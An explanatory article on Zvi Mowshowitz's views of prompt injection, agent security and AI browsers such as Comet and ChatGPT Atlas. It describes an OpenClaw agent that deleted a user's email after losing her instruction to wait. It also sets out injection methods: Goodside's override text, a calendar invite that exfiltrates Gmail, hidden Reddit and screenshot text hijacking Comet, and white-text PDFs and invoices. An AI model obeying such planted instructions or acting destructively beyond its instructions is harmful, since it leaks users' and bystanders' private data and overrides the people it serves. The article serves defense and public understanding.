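# Zvi Mowshowitz on Prompt Injection, Agent Security and AI-Enabled Cyberattacks

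## Who Zvi Mowshowitz is and how prompt injection works

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that follows artificial intelligence week by week. He often writes about the security of AI agents, which are language models that can act as well as answer, for example by opening web pages, sending email or running code. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in content the model reads, and the model obeys the attacker instead of its user. Mowshowitz reports on the people who work on the problem, which he neither discovered nor named, and argues about what users should do in the meantime.

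### The newsletter

Astral Codex Ten once introduced Zvi Mowshowitz as a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic, according to Scene Wiki's *Zvi Mowshowitz*. By his own account, his blog began with thinking and rationality, then moved to Covid and later to AI. His weekly posts began during the pandemic with a Covid post on April 17, 2020, which he didn't intend as the start of a series. He considers himself a rationalist, by which he means someone who works at matching beliefs to evidence. He also runs a small nonprofit, Balsa Research, whose first goal is to repeal the Jones Act, a US shipping law.

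He is bleak about AI risk in general. Since 2023, he has told new subscribers in his welcome post that everyone will die unless people solve a set of impossibly hard problems on the first try. When he revised the post in 2026, he listed the newer AI pieces most likely to last. He put *The Hackening* first, with a note that it is coming and readers should know what to expect.

The newsletter is free and runs to about five posts a week, including a numbered AI roundup. Mowshowitz's *AI #134*, from September 2025, has 25 headed sections, which run from practical uses of chatbots through jobs, lawsuits and legislation to the alignment of future systems and a few jokes. A recurring section, "Get My Agent On The Line", covers agents. In that issue, it opens with one sentence from Mowshowitz saying that injections by email are still unsolved. He then quotes at length Eito Miyamura, who had used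 a calendar invite to get ChatGPT to leak private email, and more briefly Pliny the Liberator, who advises against giving a model any access to email. Mowshowitz gives his own view after the quotations, in three sentences.

All the roundups are built this way, so readers can easily credit Mowshowitz with something he only quoted. He also warns that he trims and tidies quotations, usually without marking the change, and that he cannot fully check every fact at the speed he works. He tells readers to check the original where it matters.

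He was also wary of using agents himself. Elsewhere in *AI #134*, he discussed office agents that draft email and build slides. He asked whether users had to choose between a sandboxed agent (one shut off from anything it could damage) that was too annoying to bother with and an unrestricted one that should terrify them. He wrote that he had not liked his answers so far, so he had not been looking into such tools.

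### One stream of text

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by attaching a program that carries out some of what the model writes. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page. The model writes a request to open the page, and the program fetches the page and adds its text to everything the model has read so far. The model then continues writing, perhaps with another request. Connectors extend this loop to the user's own accounts on other services, such as Gmail or a calendar. Many connectors run on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic invented.

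At every turn of the loop, the model works from a single text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier output and whatever the tools returned. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains the flaw in this arrangement in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Willison wrote that if a web page contains a line asking for the user's private data to be sent to some email address, there is a very good chance that the model will send it.

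Riley Goodside demonstrated the weakness in September 2022 on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. He asked it to translate a text from English to French, but the text included an instruction to ignore that request and write "Haha pwned!!" instead. GPT-3 followed the instruction in the text, even when Goodside added a stern warning that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after the first examples. *The Economist*, in a passage that Willison reproduces, says that Willison "and others" arrived at the name independently.

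The term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting whatever a visitor typed, such as a username, between two quotation marks. Instead of a real username, an attacker enters text that starts with a closing quotation mark and continues with the command `drop table users`. The database receives one string of valid SQL and deletes the table.

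Programmers can stop this with a parameterized query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database treats whatever the visitor typed as a value, never as a command.

Willison first hoped for a prompt that worked the same way, with instructions in one field and data in another. Niel Thiart pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with two such fields, and that injections in the data field still worked. Within the week, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought the two-field prompt would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to make work given how language models were then built.

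Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached much the same position in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, points out that a database engine distinguishes commands to execute from data to store. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, or mark off the data for it, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate the two. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

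Developers do label text for current models, though. They wrap each stretch in a tag for its role (system, user, tool output and so on) and train the model to treat tool output as information and never as an order. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each role tag in turn and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag was present. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then tried it on text whose style and tag disagreed, style outweighed the tag. In three of the models, text that sounded like a user but carried the tool tag registered as 79 to 88 percent user. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70 percent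 where it was highest.

In the same paper's tests, plain injections mostly failed against agents, succeeding 0 to 2 percent of the time on every model but one, where the rate was 26 percent. Attacks that imitated the style of a more trusted role succeeded 56 to 70 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models have memorized familiar attacks without learning to tell who is speaking. If so, a good score on a list of known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

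### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Goodside's trick was a direct injection, in which the attacker types the hostile text into the application. A few days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to write that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. This embarrassed the startup but did not harm bystanders.

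In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants text where the system will later read it. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in a CV, invisible to a human reader, that tells the model to approve the candidate for interview. Ye and colleagues credit Abdelnabi and colleagues with describing this way of hijacking agents in 2023. An agent that reads email is easy to attack this way, since anyone who knows the address can send it instructions.

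A jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving out a recipe for napalm. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. The distinction matters to him because developers who think injection means coaxing rude or dangerous answers out of a chatbot tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model maker and overlook the danger to their own users.

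Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection as Willison does. Pillar Security, a vendor, notes that two standard catalogs of attacks, from OWASP (a software security organization) and MITRE (an American research organization), class jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection because both manipulate a model through crafted input. In his thread in *AI #134*, Miyamura called the text in his calendar invite a "jailbreak prompt", though it was an indirect injection by Willison's definitions.

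### The lethal trifecta

A successful prompt injection may do little harm. In June 2025, Willison described the "lethal trifecta" of conditions that let an attacker use an injection to steal data. The agent must have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it out.

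One of his examples is a connector for GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, that combined all three. It let an agent read public issues (which anyone can file), read the owner's private code, and publish proposed changes. A stranger could therefore file an issue containing instructions that led the agent to publish the private code.

People overlook how stolen data gets out. Loading an image or opening a link is enough, because the web address can contain the data. Willison describes a September 2025 demonstration by Abi Raghuram against the note-taking service Notion, which used a PDF with white text hidden on a white background. The text led Notion's agent to collect a list of clients, write it into an address and look that address up, which delivered the list to whoever ran the site.

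Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95 percent of such attacks. Willison calls 95 percent a failing grade in security because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. He therefore argues that the only dependable protection is to remove one of the three parts, and the easiest to remove is usually the ability to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, follows this logic. It limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules that hold even if a planted instruction fools the model, though OpenAI concedes that such an instruction can still distort an answer. Willison welcomed the feature but said its existence implies that the default settings are not robust against a determined data thief.

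Mowshowitz adopted the idea in *AI #134* and credited Willison. He wrote that the only known solution is "to not offer attack surface" (the points where an attacker can get input into a system), which means avoiding Willison's trifecta. He added that untrusted content includes any website with comments and every incoming message or email, so a user who gives up any one of the three parts loses much of what made the agent useful.

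The trifecta covers little besides data theft. An agent that can delete files or spend money can do damage even if it has no way to send data out. David C proposes a broader test, which assumes that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. Under this test, if the system could not tolerate the risk that remains after careful design, it may be a poor use for a language model.

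Anthropic now disputes the pessimism. In August 2026 it published an evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code, its coding agent, running in "auto mode", where automatic checks replace most requests for the user's approval. An Anthropic employee suggested the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison said he would love to believe it but wanted independent confirmation. Later that month, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way to break auto mode. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", according to Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Rehberger's result makes that hard to dispute, even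 if the easy attacks now mostly fail.

### When the user is the attacker

In all of these attacks, an outsider turns the user's own agent against the user. Examples include Miyamura's calendar invite and the attacks on Comet and ChatGPT Atlas, AI browsers that read web pages and act on them for the user.

Mowshowitz has also written about a different danger, in which the attackers are themselves the AI's users. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002, the attackers used Claude Code as their tool. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, cites reports from 2026 that hackers from Iran and China are using AI to scale up their attacks dramatically, including attacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and Britain.

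Removing one part of the trifecta does nothing against a user who wants the data sent. Protection at the source then depends on the model refusing and its developer noticing, and an attacker can use jailbreaks to get past the refusal. Someone who fears prompt injection can disconnect their email account and accept a less useful agent, but the target of an AI-assisted break-in may not have that option, because they may never have used an agent.

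## The calendar invite that leaked a ChatGPT user's email

In September 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT full support for connectors built on the Model Context Protocol, which let it read a user's Gmail, calendar, SharePoint files and Notion notes. Within days, Eito Miyamura posted a demonstration that used the new connectors to steal private email. Miyamura founded EdisonWatch, which sells companies software for controlling what AI systems do with their data, so he had a commercial interest in publicizing the danger.

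### From the invite to the inbox

The attacker needs only the victim's email address. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails*, the attacker sends a calendar invite whose text contains instructions for ChatGPT. The victim doesn't have to accept it. When the victim later asks ChatGPT to look at the calendar and help prepare for the day, ChatGPT reads the invite along with the real appointments and follows the instructions. It searches the victim's inbox for sensitive information and emails what it finds to the attacker.

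This was a security company's demonstration. OpenAI had limited the feature to developer mode and required the user to approve ChatGPT's actions by hand. Miyamura expected the approval step to fail because of decision fatigue. People who see the same question all day stop reading it, and he predicted that normal users would trust the AI and "click approve, approve, approve".

Anthropic later published figures on Claude Code that partly support him. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Mowshowitz quoted the figures in *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*, from March 2026, and wasn't surprised, since approving every action is annoying. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

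Even a careful user can approve a malicious tool. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a malicious connector posed as a "random fact of the day" tool. Once installed, it changed its own description to include instructions about the user's WhatsApp connector. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker through WhatsApp, which the user had already approved.

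Miyamura did not report his attack to OpenAI. SecurityWeek explains that AI companies are typically aware of this class of weakness. A month earlier, the security firm SafeBreach had used calendar invites against Google's Gemini to steal email, delete events and control appliances in the victim's home.

### What an email assistant would have to give up

Mowshowitz took the demonstration as a reason to keep agents away from danger altogether. His rule "to not offer attack surface" means denying an agent private data, untrusted content or a way to send data out. He didn't work out what a particular product would lose under each restriction. An email assistant would lose roughly the following.

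One way to keep private data from the assistant is to give it an empty account of its own. Pliny the Liberator, whom Mowshowitz quotes, recommends a similar approach for anyone who insists on connecting email, which is to use a burner account. An attacker who hijacks the assistant then finds nothing worth stealing. But the assistant can't look up what a client agreed to last month or notice that two meetings clash. It can still polish a draft that the user pastes in, as any chatbot can.

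Removing untrusted content means keeping the assistant from seeing anything strangers can write. It might read only the user's sent mail and messages from a list of approved senders. It would ignore unsolicited invites, so Miyamura's attack would fail at the first step. But the assistant also couldn't do most of the work people want from it, because sorting new mail largely means dealing with messages nobody asked for. Nor would the list stop every attack, since a trusted colleague can forward a hostile message or lose control of an account.

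The third option is to let the assistant read everything but send nothing. It could still summarize mail and draft replies for the user to send. It couldn't answer a message, accept an invite or book a table, and it would have to stop opening links and loading images, since a web address can carry stolen data. This is probably the smallest of the three sacrifices. In Miyamura's scenario, ChatGPT would still read the invite and might still search the inbox, but the results would stay on the victim's screen. But a planted instruction could still distort the summary, and a user who acts on a false summary can lose money even if no data leaks.

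These losses explain why Mowshowitz saw only two kinds of agent, sandboxed ones that were annoying and unrestricted ones that were terrifying. Security was only part of his reason for staying away from office agents. He also wasn't sure they were good enough to spare him from checking their work, or that learning to use them was worthwhile if better ones would soon replace them. He treated the decision as temporary and wrote that the question was when staying away would become a mistake.

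### The forecast about rare attacks

Few people were attacking agents in September 2025, which Mowshowitz called good news "for now". He presumed this would change shortly after large numbers of people exposed themselves to attacks that anyone could copy. After that, he thought the best case, even with filters monitoring the agents, was a cat-and-mouse game like the earlier ones over spam and viruses.

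The 2026 evidence supports the first half of the forecast. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July, recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections of indirect prompt injection between March and May, according to SmarterArticles. By May, they were approaching 1 percent of all the prompts the company observed. The figure needs some care, partly because Check Point sells security products. It also counts detections, so a better detector would raise it even if attackers did nothing new, and a detected attempt may have done no harm. Three months is also a short period for judging a trend. Still, a share near 1 percent is hard to call rare when an agent may read hundreds of messages and pages in a week.

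Krebs on Security (2026) reported that an injection attack reached the official release of a coding tool in January 2026. On October 22, the email protection company Sublime Security spotted a campaign aimed at finance staff. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the messages as ordinary invoice fraud with an added instruction for any agent that summarized or acted on the recipient's email. The messages impersonated a cybersecurity company, asked for about $88,000 and offered a 10 percent discount that would soon expire. The senders put the instruction in the HTML as white, one-pixel text and encoded it in special Unicode characters, so that a human reader would see only the invoice.

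The invoice campaign fits the comparison with spam well. The senders already had a fraud that worked on people, and adding a hidden paragraph took almost no effort. The hidden text might catch recipients who let an agent handle their inbox, and the rest would still see the invoice. Such attackers don't need injection to work often, which is why Mowshowitz tied the forecast to the number of people exposed.

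### The case for trusting better models

The main objection to avoiding all attack surface is that people accept imperfect security elsewhere. Email is full of fraud, but most people keep using it because filters catch enough of it. If developers can train models to ignore most planted instructions and add filters to catch the rest, the risk from an email assistant may become tolerable too.

Developers now publish relevant figures, mostly in system cards, the long safety reports they release with new models. Anthropic's are the most detailed. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against four of Anthropic's models. The tests differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

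| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Strong attacks by Gray Swan, a security firm | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

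The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the second from VentureBeat, which also reports that safeguards lowered the 78.6 percent only to 57.1. The same model, Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. An agent's task can therefore matter as much as its model, and a good score in one setting is weak evidence of how the agent will do in another.

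In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz quoted the figures in the last two rows and called the improvement "a big practical deal", reasoning that people can use agents for many more things when they are confident the agents won't be hijacked. He added that the non-Anthropic models in the comparison did about ten times worse, which matters for Miyamura's case because his target was ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 included tests of attacks on connectors, but only attacks that were already known. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that such a test can overstate the security of a model that has only memorized known attacks.

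By September 2026, Mowshowitz thought defense was beating offense. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, his review of Anthropic's next system card, he titled one section "Prompt Injection Is Approaching Solved" and judged that users could in practice assume nobody would hijack their agents, "even if you are kind of asking for it". A year earlier, his position was that the only known solution was to offer nothing to attack.

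Mowshowitz cautioned that attackers adapt, so a good test result may not last, and said he still wouldn't take unnecessary risks. He also objected that when Fable 5.1's safety classifiers flag a request, Anthropic passes the work to an older model. He wanted an option to let the task fail instead. In one of the tests where attackers could adapt, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 had actually succeeded against the fallback model, usually Opus 4.8.

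His other caveat was that a failure rate of 0.1 percent is very different from zero if someone tries a thousand times, which he considered realistic. If each attempt independently has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that all thousand fail is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Automated email makes a thousand attempts easy, and they can go to a thousand different people.

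Real attempts are not independent, though. If they were, a hundred attacks on Opus 4.5 at 4.7 percent each would almost certainly have produced a success, but Gray Swan measured a success rate of 63 percent. A model that resists one version of a trick will often resist the next. But a determined attacker learns from each failure, which the simple calculation also leaves out.

The best public evidence for the optimists comes from an experiment on a real email assistant. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited strangers to email his agent, Fiu, and try to make it reveal a secret file. Fiu ran on Opus 4.6 with a few lines of instructions against injection. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails in several languages, some inventing emergencies or posing as administrators. The secret never leaked, and Irarrázaval was less worried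 about prompt injection afterwards.

But Fiu had an easier job than most assistants. Irarrázaval had told it not to reply to email, because replying to everyone was too expensive, so it could treat nearly every request as suspect, whereas a working assistant has to act on some of what strangers ask. Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its notes that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval later changed the setup so that Fiu processed each message in a fresh context. Willison (2026) accepted that training was making attacks much harder, but said 6,000 failed attempts didn't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. He still advised against using systems vulnerable to prompt injection wherever an attack could do irreversible damage.

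### OpenClaw and his own habits

Many people had already accepted the risk by then by using OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 and formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for a request. Users connect it to their email, calendar, messaging apps and logged-in browser, and by default it checks for scheduled work every 30 minutes. It is close to the unrestricted agent that Mowshowitz had said should terrify people.

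Mowshowitz's main advice in *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*, from early 2026, was to give OpenClaw no access to anything you are unwilling to lose to an outside attacker. He counted email, calendars and WhatsApp as ways for an attacker to get in, and ruled out giving it bank passwords or credit cards at all. He admitted that this left little reason to use OpenClaw except to learn and have fun. He thought most readers should stick with something at the level of Claude Code.

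He was even stricter about Moltbook, a social network where these agents read one another's posts. In *Welcome to Moltbook*, he told owners never to connect an agent to the site if it had access to information they wouldn't want stolen, including anything on the computer. This advice again applies the trifecta argument, by having owners choose between giving an agent private data and exposing it to untrusted content.

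Other writers took different positions on using OpenClaw. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, told anyone who cared about their security or privacy not to use it, "Period." Willison, in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, gave more weight to OpenClaw's benefits, such as an agent that negotiated a car purchase with several dealers by email. He also pointed out that people were buying a separate Mac Mini for OpenClaw to protect their main computer, then connecting it to their private email anyway.

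By March, Mowshowitz was also reporting that the most downloaded add-on in OpenClaw's marketplace was malware, and he quoted a count of 341 malicious add-ons out of 2,857. He repeated his rule in *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* and noted that attackers didn't need malware, because indirect injection was enough.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, had asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the software condensed its earlier text to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting her email, which no defense against injection would have prevented, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Mowshowitz recommended backups and a remote off switch, then told readers not to do this in the first place.

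His own practice changed mainly with coding agents. In September 2025 he wasn't investigating office agents. By early 2026 he was willing to trust Claude Code broadly because it had become robust and effective enough. In March he trusted it "for most things" but was still terrified of mass deletion, and advised people to do that by hand unless they had backed everything up. In May he highly recommended auto mode, in which Claude Code seldom stops for approval, in *AI #170*. He had written in the OpenClaw post that he wanted a good general personal assistant but could wait.

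In that post, Mowshowitz also wrote that if he was still advising against such agents in a year, the reason would be that injection attacks had spread across the internet and offense was winning. He would be very surprised if defense won and the agents still weren't worth using. His September verdict on Fable 5.1 suggests that defense may win, at least for people who run the strongest models. OpenClaw also works with weaker ones. When the Chinese company behind the Kimi models launched its own hosted version of OpenClaw, Mowshowitz worried less about a government backdoor than about Kimi's weaker resistance to attack.

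## The AI browsers Comet and ChatGPT Atlas

Miyamura's attack worked only on someone who had connected ChatGPT to their email. An AI browser needs no such connection, because people are already logged in to their email, shops and bank, and the agent can use those accounts as they would. It also reads pages that strangers can write on. Anthropic explained in November 2025 that injection is more dangerous in a browser partly because any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an attacker's instructions. A browser agent can also open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and an attacker who hijacks it can make it do any of these.

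Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another, so a malicious page in one tab can't read the email open in the next. The policy doesn't restrict an agent, because an agent moves between sites the way its user does. Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of the browser company Brave wrote in *Agentic Browser Security* that such protections are "effectively useless" once an agent follows a page's instructions.

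### Brave's tests of Comet

While building its own browsing agent, Brave examined competing products, including Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity. When a user asked Comet to summarize a page, it sent part of the page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request.

To show the danger, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When the user clicked the button to summarize the page, the agent looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It read the code in the user's Gmail, then posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment, which would let an attacker take over the Perplexity account. That one click combined all three parts of the lethal trifecta, with Reddit supplying both the untrusted content and the way to send data out.

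Perplexity had trouble fixing the flaw. Brave reported it on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity had a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. By August 13 the flaw seemed to be gone. Brave published its findings on August 20, then found in further testing that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack.

In October, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described another way to inject prompts into Comet, which let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The researchers put instructions in an image, in a color so close to the background that a person wouldn't notice them. Comet extracted the words and passed them to the model along with the user's question. A filter that checked only the page's text would have missed them.

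Chaikin and Sahib also tested the Fellou browser, which somewhat resisted hidden instructions but followed visible ones. The attack worked when the user just asked Fellou to open the page, without requesting a summary. They concluded that injection was a "systemic challenge" for all AI browsers. They had a rival product to promote, and we can't tell from a few successful demonstrations how often such attacks would work. But they showed the same weakness in products from different companies, so one careless developer is unlikely to be the cause.

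Mowshowitz said little about Comet at the time. In *AI #131 Part 1*, from August 2025, his own comment was "AI browsers from non-Anthropic sources? Oh, the safety you won't have." He followed it with Brave's summary of the flaw and a post by a user named Zack, who warned that someone could drain your bank account while you scrolled through Reddit. Brave also considered bank accounts at risk, but in its demonstration it took over a Perplexity account.

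Mowshowitz made an exception for Anthropic because it had just announced Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in the user's existing browser. He called it "a huge deal" and reproduced Anthropic's long list of risks under the comment "Do not say you were not warned." Anthropic limited the trial to 1,000 users, blocked banking sites and recommended a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts.

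Willison doubted that Anthropic or anyone else could make such a product safe. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), he repeated his expectation from two days before the launch that the whole concept of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed". Anthropic had been franker about the danger than its competitors, but its later tests give Willison some support. In those tests, 10.7 percent of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models at the time, with the safeguards Claude for Chrome had at launch.

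### Trusting OpenAI and trusting its agent

OpenAI released Atlas for Mac in October 2025, the same month as Brave's second report. Atlas was a version of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, with ChatGPT built in. Users could chat about the page they were on, and paying subscribers could turn on an agent mode. Atlas also saved notes on what users browsed if they gave permission.

In his review, *Cloud Compute Atlas*, Mowshowitz wrote that using Atlas as a main browser required users to trust OpenAI with their data and to trust its AI not to fall for an injection "or otherwise get you into serious trouble". Using Atlas only for particular tasks required less trust on both counts.

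Mowshowitz objected to giving OpenAI his data through Atlas. He trusted OpenAI substantially, but much less than Google, which he had already accepted as a point of failure for his own security. Using Atlas wouldn't end his dependence on Google, so it would add a second company whose failure could hurt him. He also hadn't seen OpenAI commit to keeping browsing data from advertisers and other third parties.

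Users who distrust OpenAI with their data can choose another company, but they would still face prompt injection, which Mowshowitz described as "a general problem rather than an OpenAI problem". Because nobody had solved it, he called the whole thing "radioactive if it touches potentially corrupted inputs". This is compatible with his August remark about non-Anthropic browsers if every agent is vulnerable but some developers defend theirs better. Anthropic's models did later resist injection much better than their competitors in Gray Swan's tests.

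### The safeguards in Atlas

Mowshowitz listed the precautions OpenAI had taken. The agent couldn't run code, open other apps or reach the user's files. It had no access to saved passwords, payment methods or autofill data. It paused before purchases and before sensitive actions on sensitive sites, though he worried about sites that OpenAI hadn't identified as sensitive. Users could also choose a "logged out mode", in which the agent worked without their credentials.

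Most of these measures limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, though some are less effective than they seem. For example, an agent in a logged-in browser can read the user's email without their password, as the Comet demonstration showed. Logged-out mode is more effective because it gives the agent no access to private accounts. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. Brave had asked browser makers to keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and to require the user's involvement in sensitive actions.

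OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, gave a fuller account the day after Brave's October report. Willison reproduces much of it in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). Stuckey described attacks OpenAI had staged on its own agent, training that rewarded the model for ignoring malicious instructions, and systems to detect and block attacks. Even so, he called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to put serious time and money into exploiting it.

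Stuckey recommended logged-out mode whenever a task didn't require an account. He considered logged-in mode suitable for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. He contrasted this with telling the agent to review your email and do whatever was needed. On sensitive sites, a "Watch Mode" was supposed to stop the agent when the user moved to another tab.

Willison liked logged-out mode and saw an advantage in OpenAI's ability to watch for new attacks across all its users. Watch Mode impressed him less, because when he tried Atlas on GitHub and on a banking site, the agent kept working after he had switched to another application. More broadly, he complained that logged-in mode left security decisions to ordinary people, which he called an unfair burden on almost any user.

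Stuckey said OpenAI's long-term goal was an agent you could trust like your "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend". Mowshowitz replied that this was a long way off and that OpenAI knew it.

### Which tasks he would hand over

Before giving his own advice, Mowshowitz asked three AI models for security-focused research reports on Atlas. He thought Claude Sonnet 4.5's was the best. It advised 99 percent of users to stick with Chrome. It also advised against ever using Atlas for anything confidential, financial or critical, storing payment methods in it, or letting it act unmonitored. The report from ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes along with Atlas, was less cautious. It advised against giving Atlas unsupervised tasks that you wouldn't let another human do unsupervised, but Mowshowitz didn't think that was enough.

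Mowshowitz's own advice was more permissive than Claude's. He considered reading and other passive browsing mostly fine because he saw no attack surface in them, and he thought the main question was whether the AI features were useful. But Brave's attack on Comet had started with someone reading a Reddit post and asking for a summary. Passive reading is safe from that attack only if the model that reads the page can't act on the user's accounts. His advice therefore makes more sense for chatting about a page than for using Atlas's agent mode.

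Mowshowitz called email, social media and writing for publication the "tricky questions". Some of Atlas's features promised to be most useful for email. But email and social media both let in text from anyone and allowed the agent to send things out in the user's name. He wouldn't use unsupervised agent mode with either, though he thought the rest of the browser was fine for them. For writing, the answer depended on what the user was writing. He felt comfortable opening his own newsletter's editor in Atlas, but the autocomplete feature he wanted to try didn't work there.

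Mowshowitz was willing to let the agent use social media while he watched, "but if you're watching it then what's the point?" If a task takes ten minutes by hand and the agent also takes ten minutes while the user watches every step, the user saves some clicking but no time. Having to enter passwords or payment details by hand makes the agent even less useful. Mowshowitz thought that for many simple tasks, security worries cancelled out the time the agent saved.

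An agent can still save time when checking the result is much quicker than doing the work. Mowshowitz's best example was online shopping, such as ordering everything in a recipe, because the user can check the cart at the end. He also liked commands that people repeat often, since they don't need to check them from scratch each time. Checking the cart would catch the wrong groceries, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent had read a hostile product review and sent someone the user's address.

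Despite these risks, Mowshowitz thought everyone with access should probably experiment more with browser agents, because an agent in the user's own browser was far less trouble than OpenAI's earlier one, which ran in the cloud.

### Risky products and inattentive users

Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI was in effect relying on Atlas users not to take stupid risks, and that this was fine. He supports offering people products that let them take such risks, but "you have to know this and then not take them."

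A company can inform users of the risks by publishing clear warnings, as Anthropic did for Claude for Chrome. Avoiding the risks is harder, because users have to stay careful after reading the warning. Miyamura expected people to approve an agent's requests out of habit, and people who do this may already know that prompt injection exists. Mowshowitz's argument therefore works well for attentive hobbyists but less well for the mass market that OpenAI was after.

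Other people are also at risk. An inbox contains messages from clients, relatives and doctors who never agreed to let an agent read them. If a hijacked agent leaks those messages, the user's willingness to take the risk doesn't settle whether it was fair to everyone else. This is a reason to choose defaults that keep a careless user reasonably safe, such as starting the agent logged out, though it doesn't require banning the product.

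Mowshowitz came close to this view when he discussed Claude for Chrome's permission requests. John Hughes, a user he quoted, complained that the extension asked too often, even when little was at stake. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a little paranoid but called it "the right mistake to make". He wanted ways to approve groups of sites at once, and noted that the requests became less frequent as users approved more sites. People should be more likely to read the requests if there are fewer of them. But many people would approve Reddit without being able to trust everyone who posts there.

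He preferred Claude for Chrome to Atlas, mostly for practical reasons. The extension worked inside the browser he already used and let him choose a model for side chats, while Atlas lacked basic Chrome features such as tab groups. In *AI #139* he said he would stick with Claude for Chrome and test agent modes only when "a safe and appropriate bounded opportunity arises".

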